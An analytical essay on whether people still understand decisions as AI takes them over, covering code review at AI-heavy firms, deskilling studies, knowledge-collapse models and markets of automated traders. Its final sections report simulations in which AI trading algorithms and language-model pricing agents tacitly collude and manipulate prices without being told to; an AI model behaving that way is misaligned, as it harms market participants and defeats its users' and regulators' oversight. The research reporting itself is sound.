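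The students worked in 14 chains of five people. Each student had five attempts, and everyone except the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, and the maximum possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47. Random guessing among the three permitted answers would get about 3.3 right. So the students knew a little about how the wheel worked, but the last ones knew no more than the first, even though their wheels were faster.

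The researchers ran another 14 chains in which students could also pass on a written theory. This made no clear difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that mentioned both factors that mattered. Another 32 received a theory about just one of them, and they understood that factor better and the other worse than students who inherited no theory. The remaining 18 received irrelevant theories. An incomplete explanation may therefore stop people from noticing things they would otherwise have discovered.

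If a firm's routines develop in a similar way, its staff may be very good at their jobs without being able to explain why their methods work. But Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students didn't move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that would have slowed the wheel in every respect. They could also see within a minute or so whether a change had worked, which people in business often can't. A company that changes its supplier or its advertising may have to wait months for a result, and even then it may not know what caused it. Without some idea of why things work, it would be hard to learn from such results.

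The experiment raises a problem for the definition of coverage. A student who copied the last arrangement and moved one weight outwards could say what she did, why she did it and what would have made her stop, so we would have to say that she understood her decision, although she couldn't explain the physics. The supervisor of the exporter's purchasing system can say something similar about why she leaves it switched on. But the student can point to a feature of the wheel that she chose, while the supervisor can't say which feature of the beans mattered. This difference is real, but smaller than a defender of distributed understanding might hope.

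#### People's overestimates of what they can explain

We also could not find out how much people understood just by asking them. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a detailed explanation of how the devices worked. People tended to lower their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

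They found that the illusion was much weaker for facts, stories and procedures than for explanations. Knowing a job is partly knowing procedures, so workers may be fairly good judges of whether they can do the job, but they are probably worse judges of whether they know why the method works. A survey that accepted workers' claims to know why would overstate coverage, perhaps by a lot.

#### A billion pages, or four million

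The sceptic's best example comes from finance. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, calculated how much an investor would have had to read to understand one of the complicated products that banks sold before the financial crisis. Haldane, who was responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, chose a product called a CDO-squared. It consists of several layers:

- A mortgage-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on about 5,000 home loans.
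- A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, bundles together parts of about 150 such securities.
- A CDO-squared bundles together parts of about 125 CDOs.

A CDO-squared could be built on as many as 93,750,000 mortgages. The legal document for a typical mortgage-backed security is 200 pages long, and those for a CDO and a CDO-squared are 300 pages each. Haldane said that an investor in a CDO-squared would need to read more than a billion pages to understand it.

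The billion seems to be a mistake, because the formula in his table multiplies the 300 pages for each CDO by the pages for the securities inside it instead of adding them. Each CDO requires 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages, as another row of the table shows. The total for the CDO-squared is then 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages. An investor who read 200 pages a day for 250 days a year would finish in about 76 years. The reading would take less time if the same securities appeared in several CDOs, but Haldane's point still holds. He also showed his audience a chart of how such products fitted together, and said he wouldn't describe it because it would take too long and he doubted he had the ability.

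Before today's AI systems, there were already financial products that hardly any buyer could have understood in full. There may still have been people who understood the parts, since someone approved each mortgage and someone drafted each document. But their knowledge clearly didn't overlap, and an investor at the top of the structure knew almost nothing about the loans at the bottom. Haldane compares the investors to people eating an exotic hot dog who don't know the name of the cow or pig inside it.

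Haldane's speech also shows a weakness in the measure of overlap. A bank that buys insurance from another bank can check that its neighbour is sound. But the second bank may depend on 50 other firms, and each of those may depend on 50 more, up to 2,500 in all at that step. In one Bank of England simulation, each firm the insurer dealt with had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and nobody knew much about the links between them. The possible prices for the insurance spanned 0.27 percentage points when the insurer dealt with two such firms, and 0.87 points when it dealt with 50. In a long chain like the one for coffee, several people may have a chance to stop an error, but in a dense network like this, what happens two or three steps away can matter as much as what happens to one's neighbours, and checking the neighbours doesn't help with that.

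The sceptic is right that understanding before AI was often shallow and that people couldn't always check their neighbours. But the evidence doesn't show that, for most decisions in ordinary business, nobody could give a reason. The wheel experiment shows only that people can manage without deep understanding, and the CDO-squared shows only that buyers can manage without understanding what they buy. Understanding was more likely spread patchily, with many people following rules they couldn't justify and others who could have told them the reason.

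### From few to none

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks few people understand finance and worries that AI will reduce the number to zero. He has said that governments didn't regulate CDOs properly because few people understood them, and that AI could create far more complicated products. At a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, he asked what would happen if nobody understood finance. According to The Sociable, he warned of an unprecedented political and social crisis, with power moving from people to algorithms. Štandard's *Harari*, a Slovak news report, describes a later talk at the World Economic Forum in which he compared people to horses, which can see their owners exchange them for shiny round objects but can't understand money.

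If Harari is talking about the whole financial system in detail, the number of people who understand it was already zero, for the reasons Hayek gave. Harari's contrast between few and none makes more sense for particular products and decisions. If the number of people who understand a certain kind of contract falls from a thousand to ten, coverage doesn't change, because one person is enough to cover a decision. Coverage disappears when the last of the ten retires. By this measure, going from few to none is a different kind of change from going from many to few.

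The definition may create this difference, because it counts only whether at least one person understands. For catching mistakes, the number of experts could matter too. Suppose each expert has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n experts notices it is then 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 99.9 per cent with ten experts, 97 per cent with five, 75 per cent with two and 50 per cent with one. Going from ten experts to five lowers the chance by only 3 percentage points, while losing the last one lowers it by 50. Losing the last expert therefore does the most damage, but the damage begins well before that. Real experts often learn from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes, so ten of them may be worth less than the formula suggests.

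For explanations, going from one expert to none is different from going from many to a few. One expert can still teach others and tell a regulator why a contract pays out when it does. Once no expert is left, someone has to work it out again from the beginning, if they can. Hardwig's chain of trust also needs only one person at the end.

But a single expert isn't much protection if nobody else can check what they say. An investor is in a poor position if the only person who understands a product is also selling it. Going from two independent experts to one may therefore matter as much to ordinary people as going from one to none. Harari's contrast is most worrying where the few who understood were honest, willing to explain themselves and able to correct one another. Where they were not, people had already lost much of the benefit of that understanding before AI was involved.

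## How far AI is removing people's understanding of their own part

Understanding of a decision can disappear when the last expert retires, but AI could also remove it while everyone involved is still at work. Suppose the exporter's buyer in the coffee example starts using an AI system to choose lots of beans. If she reads its choice, sees why it is a good one and can reject it, someone still understands the purchase. If she approves the choice because the last hundred were fine, or the system buys the beans without anyone looking, coverage, the share of decisions that someone understands, falls. Approval without understanding is hard to count because the firm's records would look the same if she had understood the choice.

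### Who reads the code

Software has the best data because programmers record every change. A developer who wants to alter a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the shared code.

At some companies AI now writes most of these changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's own AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are the company's figures about its own product, and they don't measure how much of the code anyone understood.

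*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company reached that target ten months later, when the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. By then it labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

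| What colleagues did with a pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Did not review it | 11% | 32% |

The figures are approximate, so the last column adds up to slightly more than 100 per cent. If these figures have the same starting period as the growth in volume, there were 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it. Colleagues commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so people were examining more changes than before. But the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

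Before AI, it was fairly safe to assume that a developer who submitted a code change understood it, even if nobody reviewed it, because the developer had usually written it. Review was mainly evidence that a colleague also knew enough about the work to notice an error. When AI writes the code, the developer who submits it may not understand it, so skipping review can leave nobody who does.

The company's software didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers were checking 84 per cent of pull requests, up from 19 per cent, and may have caught mistakes that people used to catch. After June 2025, AI-written changes also drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month,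 which suggests that colleagues were still checking them. The researchers warn that their measures could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so they regard the effects they found as an upper bound for the industry.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code rose and people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most of the work, hundreds or thousands of AI agents run at once, and people step in only for exceptions. He said Anthropic was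 one step short of this and moving toward it. These remarks show that people already leave some decisions unread, but they come from people at the companies that make the tools, who have probably gone further than almost anyone else.

### How much people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers understand code that AI has helped them write. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to build two features with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner,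 but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a person needs most when checking a machine's work.

The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code, and they averaged less than 40 per cent. Four of these handed over the whole task and were the fastest. Another twelve used the assistant in ways associated with average scores of 65 per cent or more. Seven of them asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, three asked for explanations along with the code, and two let the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result. The last two averaged 86 per cent, although their approach looked almost the same as handing over the task.

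These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious engineers would have scored well anyway. But the comparison shows why it is hard to infer understanding from company records. An engineer who delegated everything and couldn't explain the code could submit the same pull request, with the same label, as one who questioned the code afterwards and could explain it.

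The trial measured what people learned about an unfamiliar tool within about an hour. It doesn't show whether the gap lasts, or whether experienced engineers lose their understanding of programs they already know well. Writing code by hand didn't guarantee understanding either, since the group without AI got a third of the questions wrong.

An experiment with programming students supports the same conclusion. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students tried to recall a line from the code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 22 of the 26 who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used it. At a later test, 1 of the 26 could recall nothing, compared with 12 of the 29. People can understand a program without remembering its wording, but those 12 would probably have had to reread their code before they could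 explain it.

### Doctors looking for polyps

There is less evidence from outside software. Some of the most direct comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor still looks at each mark and decides what it is, but the AI might weaken the doctor's ability to spot polyps it misses.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The study was not a randomised trial,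 so the drop may be due to differences in the patients they saw.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such drop in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures at the first stage, 26.7 per cent at the second and 27.2 per cent at the third. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the beginning, so using AI seems to have taught them nothing lasting.

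The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower one means doctors found growths less often after using AI. The plausible range for this ratio was 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so a modest loss of skill would fit both. However, the studies counted different growths in different patients, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage. Doctors may be losing a little skill or none.

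### How a community's knowledge could shrink

These studies follow individuals for an hour or, at most, a few years. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to ask what could happen to a whole community over generations. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The model rests on these assumptions:

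- A good decision needs both kinds, and context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- People who work hard to understand their own case also produce a little general knowledge, which the community shares. An engineer who tracks down a rare fault, for example, may write up the cause for others.
- Nobody takes this benefit to others into account when deciding how hard to work.
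- AI gives advice about each person's own case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

In the model, people have less reason to work out their own case as the AI's advice improves, so they add less to the shared stock of general knowledge. Because the next generation inherits less of this knowledge, it gains less from learning and makes even less effort. Relying on AI is a sensible choice for each person, but it leaves later generations worse off.

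If X is the stock of general knowledge, A the amount people add to it in one generation and D the pace at which the world changes, the stock passed on to the next generation is given by

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + A) + D

Suppose D is 0.05 and people add 10 units in each generation. A stock of 10 then stays at 10, because 1/20 + 0.05 = 1/10. If AI leads people to halve their contribution to 5 units and their effort then stays the same, the stock gradually falls to about 7.8 and stays there. In the model, however, a smaller stock makes learning less rewarding, so people cut their effort again and the stock falls further.

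Whether this decline levels off depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. If a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, the community's knowledge always settles above zero, though at a lower level when the AI is more accurate. If effort falls by more than 4 per cent, knowledge can fall to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. This happens if the community starts with too little knowledge, or with any amount if the AI is accurate enough. Collapse requires a very strong response, because at the 4 per cent threshold, halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth.

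Nobody knows how strong the response is in practice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, notes that it hasn't been measured and disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. If an AI system discovers how a disease works and doctors can learn from the discovery, the shared stock of knowledge may grow while each doctor studies less. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some new knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, and there the worst outcome leaves the community with some general knowledge instead of none. They also point out that minimum years of medical training keep doctors' effort from falling very far. The critique accepts that the danger is real but disputes that catastrophe is inevitable. It cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer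 each other's questions. The model predicts this kind of decline, but the figure doesn't show that programmers as a group know less.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People and institutions may invest less in human skill as AI becomes the better investment. A firm that spends its training budget on AI systems ends up with less capable staff, which gives it even less reason to train them. This problem calls for a different remedy from the one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where people still need knowledge and better ways of sharing it always help. Better sharing would not give an employer a reason to train someone whose work an AI system does more cheaply.

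### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

AI can also teach. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial at Wuhan University in which 187 dental students spent a week learning a practical skill from videos, some of them with ChatGPT as well. In a later test without AI, the ChatGPT group did better by 0.67 standard deviations, which put its average student ahead of about three-quarters of those who had only the videos. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned to program with an AI code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one, both immediately and a week later. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained more from a system built for teaching than from a plain AI assistant, but comparing two AI tools doesn't show whether either is better than studying without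 AI.

People at work may not use AI this way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though some may have asked because they were struggling. An employee with a deadline is similarly tempted to take the answer and move on, so the teaching trials show only that people can use AI without losing understanding.

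A more ambitious reply is that people's understanding shifts to a different part of the work. Programmers once wrote instructions for the processor directly. Most now write in more readable languages and leave the translation to a program called a compiler. Few of them could follow its output, but hardly anyone thinks this means they don't understand their own software. AI may be another such step, after which engineers will understand the design of a system and leave the individual lines of code to a machine. There are hints of people moving into new tasks at the company He and colleagues studied. Managers there had previously written little code, and they increased their output by about 86 per cent after adopting AI, much more than the engineers did.

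But a compiler follows rules its makers understand and carries out choices the programmer has already made. A request in plain English leaves many choices open, and the AI system makes them. If an engineer asks for a sign-up page and the system decides how long to keep customers' passwords, she may not know it made that decision. Coverage would continue after a move to higher-level work only if people still knew about the choices that matter. Neither He and colleagues nor Shen and Tamkin tested whether engineers who write less code get better at design.

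Software is also an unusual industry. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 per cent of developers said they used AI every day, but we can't assume the same of farmers or shop managers. People can also use AI often without handing decisions to it, for example by asking a chatbot to tidy up their emails. Even at a company that made AI use a priority, adopting it raised developers' output by only about 12 per cent in code repositories created before 2022, which could be chance, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones. AI is unlikely to have removed people's understanding of work it has barely changed.

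### What nobody has measured

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that companies' usage data cover enormous numbers of people but don't show what those people are learning, while controlled experiments show learning but involve few people. The paper argues that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

No study measures coverage or overlap across a whole industry. He et al. counted reviews at one company, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. Shen and Tamkin tested understanding directly, but with an exercise rather than software in use. There is also no earlier measurement to compare with, so if a survey next year found that people could explain only 60 per cent of the decisions in some industry, we wouldn't know whether AI had reduced the figure or it had always been that low.

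The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies come close to measuring coverage. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without AI. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. Otherwise, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only a twentieth would fail, it would take 90. Estimating the failure rate to within 10 percentage points would take up to about 100.

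The same method could work in a bank or a warehouse, though each audit would take skilled people a lot of time. It would also have to go further than the version for AI companies, which doesn't require staff to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what experts in the field generally understand. Under that version, a developer could pass every audit of how it built a purchasing system even if nobody could explain any of the system's purchases.

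## Whether markets work when the traders do not understand

The battery maker's customers might still get their batteries on time and at a fair price even if nobody could explain any purchase its system made. The Hayekian reply suggests that they would, because people have fared well in market economies that nobody understood. That premise is hard to test for everything an economy does, but economists have closely studied one task, coordination, which here means getting goods from the people who can supply them most cheaply to the people who value them most.

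### Traders that bid at random

Much of this research uses the double auction, a market in which buyers announce what they will pay (bids) and sellers announce what they will accept (asks). In the usual version, traders can do this at any time, and two of them make a deal when a bid is at least as high as an ask. In an experiment, researchers privately tell each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what it costs to supply. A deal creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price determines how they share the gain, not its size. The market's efficiency is the total gain as a share of the largest possible total.

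Suppose four buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4, four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each person trades at most one unit. The total gain is largest when the buyers who value the good at 10 and 8 buy from the sellers with costs of 3 and 5, which gives 18 − 8 = 10. A third deal would lower the total, because the next buyer values the good at 6 and the next seller's cost is 7. At a price of 6.50, only the first two buyers and the first two sellers want to trade.

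Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that chose their bids and asks at random. The programs learned nothing from earlier deals and did not try to earn a profit, but they had a budget limit. A buyer program could bid anything from zero up to its value, and a seller program could ask anything from its cost up to some maximum. With this limit, efficiency came close to 100 per cent, which LiCalzi (2011) describes as similar to the results of human traders. After comparing these programs with others that had no limit, Gode and Sunder attributed most of the efficiency to the budget limit and the auction rules, and little to the traders' intelligence.

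The budget limit rules out losses but not waste. In our example, each of these outcomes is possible without anyone losing money:

| Deals (buyer's value and seller's cost) | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 10 and 3, 8 and 5 | 10 |
| 10 and 9, 8 and 3, 6 and 5 | 7 |
| 10 and 9, 8 and 7, 6 and 5, 4 and 3 | 4 |

The last outcome has the most deals and the smallest gain, because the sellers at 7 and 9 supply goods that cost more than the buyers at 4 and 6 value them. If random traders often ended up there, their efficiency would be poor.

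The wrong people rarely trade, because a buyer with a low value can't bid high. Suppose that in each round of our example every buyer bids at random up to their value, every seller asks at random between their cost and 13, and the highest bidder deals with the lowest asker if the bid at least matches the ask. The buyer whose value is 10 makes the highest bid about 51 per cent of the time, the buyer at 8 about 31 per cent, and the other two together only 17 per cent. The same percentages apply to the sellers, starting with the cheapest. If the highest bid is too low, everyone tries again, which makes the wrong traders even less likely to deal. In about 88 per cent of first deals, both the buyer and the seller ought to trade. When the wrong buyer does trade, it is usually the one at 6 rather than the one at 4, so the mistake tends to be small.

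This result is better evidence for the Hayekian reply than the prosperity of real economies, because nobody understands the individual decisions or the whole. Nobody can explain why a program bid 6.20 rather than 3.10, or why it made any other bid, yet the goods go to roughly the right people.

Still, the programs weren't completely ignorant, because the researchers set each one's budget limit using an accurate figure for what the good was worth to it. A real firm has to work out for itself what a tonne of lithium is worth, which depends on its orders, its stocks and what else it could make. If it hands that judgement to an AI system too, Gode and Sunder's result doesn't show whether the system will get it right. The result also assumes a well-designed auction. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how exchanges have repeatedly rebuilt their rules,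 for floor traders, for high-speed trading and now for AI agents. So a market may still need some people who understand its rules, even if its traders understand nothing.

### The right buyers at the wrong price

Efficiency measures whether goods go to the people who value them most. Hayek's argument also requires prices to carry information, so that tin users cut back when a mine floods even if they know nothing about the flood. Random traders are much worse at producing such prices.

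Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that random traders' average price can be well away from the competitive price when supply and demand are not mirror images, and that the size of the error follows from probability theory. Cliff and Bruten conclude that Gode and Sunder's markets produced good prices because of the particular conditions they chose.

In an extreme case, ten sellers can each supply a unit at a cost of 5, and only four buyers want one, each valuing it at 10. Sellers competing for the business would undercut one another until the price was close to 5. Sellers who choose prices at random, but never below cost, would usually ask more than 5, so the average price would be higher. All four buyers would still get their unit, and the market would be perfectly efficient. But if the price averages 7, a newcomer who can produce at 6 may build a factory, although six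 sellers who can produce at 5 already have no buyers.

Cliff and Bruten then gave the programs a simple form of learning, so that they adjusted their bids and asks as trading went on. These "zero-intelligence-plus" programs behaved significantly more like human traders. This learning falls far short of understanding the market, so the finding only slightly weakens the Hayekian's case. Sunder now takes a middle position, writing in *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) that some important market outcomes hold up however simple the traders are, while others are sensitive to their intelligence.

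Random trading also wouldn't last in a market where people can choose how to trade. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman ran a learning algorithm in markets full of zero-intelligence traders, and it found better strategies. Traders in real markets are trying to do well, and they can also find ways to profit by making the market worse.

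### The Hayek hypothesis

Before anyone tried random programs, the economist Vernon Smith had run many laboratory markets with people. In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (2010 online edition), he examined what he called the Hayek hypothesis. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht return to it in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, about forty years after Smith's paper first appeared. They state it as a prediction that traders will achieve a large part of the possible gains even if they are few, set prices themselves, know little beyond their own preferences, may have wrong expectations, and have nobody directing the market. A standard textbook market, by contrast, has so many traders that none can influence the price.

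Smith found strong support for the hypothesis in the laboratory. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues add a theoretical reason why a few traders may be enough. A theorem from around 1980 shows that, under certain conditions, any stable outcome in which at least two buyers and two sellers trade is also a competitive one. Our example just meets this minimum. The theorem describes traders who behave as if they knew everything about one another, but Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that people can reach the same outcome by watching prices over repeated rounds.

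They also review field experiments, which use people such as professional traders instead of students. These generally support Hayek, with some exceptions. In some settings, experienced entrepreneurs and the spread of price information each made it harder for a market to achieve the gains from trade.

Smith's markets are weaker evidence about distributed understanding than Gode and Sunder's. His subjects had no view of the whole market, but they knew what a unit was worth to them and could presumably have explained most of their bids. The experiments therefore support the claim that nobody needs to understand the whole system, but they don't show that traders can also do without understanding their own part of it.

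### Markets as a way of finding things out

Smith's method sets aside an idea Hayek thought central, that people work out how much they value things partly by competing for them. An experimenter who wants to measure efficiency has to fix the traders' values in advance. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that they follow Smith in relaxing Hayek's assumption.

Hayek developed the idea in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He compared competition to a sporting contest or an examination, which would be pointless if everyone already knew who would do best. On this view, firms compete because nobody knows beforehand which goods people will want or how to make them cheaply. Israel Kirzner, a later economist in the same Austrian school, argued that the entrepreneur's distinctive contribution is alertness, the ability to notice profit opportunities others have overlooked. Neither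 idea fits easily into the worked example, where buyers already know that the good is worth 10 or 8 to them and sellers can't invent anything.

A Hayekian has reason to worry about AI agents. In April 2026, Mises Wire, the commentary site of the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics, published *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*. The article argues that a buyer's agent has a formula for its budget and requirements, a seller's agent has one for its margins and capacity, and the price they agree on contains nothing that wasn't already implicit in the two formulas. It describes the result as "closer to central planning than to a market economy", with people setting the agents' objectives as planners set production targets.

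The argument assumes that agents only carry out objectives that people fixed beforehand. That fairly describes a program that reorders envelopes from the cheapest listed supplier. It fits agents based on language models poorly, because their users give them instructions in ordinary language that leave a great deal open. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025. About 70 people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate, and then stepped aside. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Such an agent may have to judge what its user would think of an offer that neither had foreseen.

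Fixed objectives wouldn't prevent discovery anyway. *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies* likens trade between agents to a game in which each player knows what the others stand to gain, but an agent can have a fixed objective without knowing the other side's. In our example, every trader's limit is fixed, and no trader knows at the start that the competitive price is between 6 and 7, but trading can reveal it. Trading between agents with private limits can likewise reveal that tin has become scarce, the kind of discovery Hayek described in 1945.

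Two traders' objectives don't settle the price even when both know the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents bargain over a single good. When two copies of the model Grok 4.7 had this information and could exchange up to six messages, the seller got an average of 98.7 per cent of the gain from the trade if it opened the bargaining and 17.4 per cent if the buyer did. For a good that costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, those shares give prices of about 79.50 and 47. Because the price changed with who spoke first, it wasn't a discovery about the good either.

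The stronger part of the Austrian objection concerns wants that people haven't formed yet. Someone may have to look at cars before she learns that she prefers a smaller one, and an agent can't report a preference she doesn't have. Knowledge Problem, a newsletter that takes a Hayekian view of AI agents, argues that once agents handle the transactions, the hard part becomes expressing and learning what people want. An agent might help by asking good questions, but it might also save its user from looking at cars, so that she never learns she likes the small ones.

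The Mises Wire commentary simply asserts that agents are "structurally incapable" of Kirzner's alertness, but there is a little evidence the other way. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, in which agents exchanged several goods, a GPT-5.1 agent claimed that no beneficial trade existed. The Gemini agent on the other side disputed this and secured the best exchange possible. This is a modest kind of alertness, because the researchers had already fixed what each good was worth and the agent only had to find the trade. Nobody has shown that agents can spot demand for a product that doesn't yet exist.

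Mises Wire's main evidence comes from digital advertising, where software has bought and sold space for more than a decade. It cites an estimate that $41.4 billion is lost to fraud worldwide in a year and says that fraud takes between 20 and 30 per cent of spending, but $41.4 billion is only about 4 per cent of what it calls a trillion-dollar advertising market. More importantly, the commentary doesn't compare this with how much fraud there would be if people bought the same advertisements by hand. Bots that imitate viewers are a serious problem for automated buyers because the buyers can't check what they are getting, but this doesn't show that the buyers' objectives are fixed.

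This dispute matters for the Hayekian reply because Hayekians are on both sides of it. If people fared well because millions of them were trying things out and noticing what others had missed, then an economy that no longer relied on them would have lost something, even though nobody understood the old one either. Other Hayekians expect the market process to continue with new participants. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* predicts that millions of AI agents will buy, sell and compete, and will help to form prices in ways that no planner could predict. It argues that more computing power makes the economy more complex, so it never becomes easier to plan. That is a good argument against an AI planner, but it leaves open whether people could still learn what they need to know from prices.

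### What AI traders do to prices

#### Holding back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a financial market with AI speculators, extending a well-known model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period an asset has a true value, which the speculators know and other people don't. Some traders buy and sell at random, and the speculators place their own orders without seeing those orders. When the asset is worth more than people expect, the speculators' buying pushes the price up, closer to the true value.

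The speculators earn more if they all trade less, because smaller orders move the price less. In the standard one-period version of Kyle's model, if n equally informed speculators compete, the price moves on average n/(n + 1) of the way from the expected value to the true one. If they act as a single trader, it moves only half of the way. With four speculators, an expected value of 100 and a true value of 110, the price averages 108 when they compete and 105 when they act together.

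Dou and colleagues let algorithmic speculators learn by trial and error. The algorithms came to earn more than competition would allow, and an earlier version of the paper describes them as doing so "without agreement, communication, or intent". When there was little random trading, they relied on price triggers, in which each algorithm trades cautiously until an unusual price movement suggests that another has stopped doing so, and then trades aggressively as punishment. When there was a lot of random trading, they reached a similar result by a different mechanism. In later work, Goldstein (2026) reports that such algorithms can also manipulate prices, and that collusion and manipulation can make prices less informative and more volatile.

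These results come from simulations, and according to Goldstein's slides, there isn't enough data to study the effect in real markets. In the simulations, the traders know the truth about the asset, yet the price reflects less of it. Gode and Sunder's random traders could never produce this result because they were too simple to hold back. Gode and Sunder's market worked because traders competed, whether they meant to or not, and more capable traders may stop competing without anyone planning it.

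Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found a similar result with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market, and the prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to cooperate. Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* describes a recent experiment of the same type, in which two agents were told to maximise profit and had no tools for communicating.

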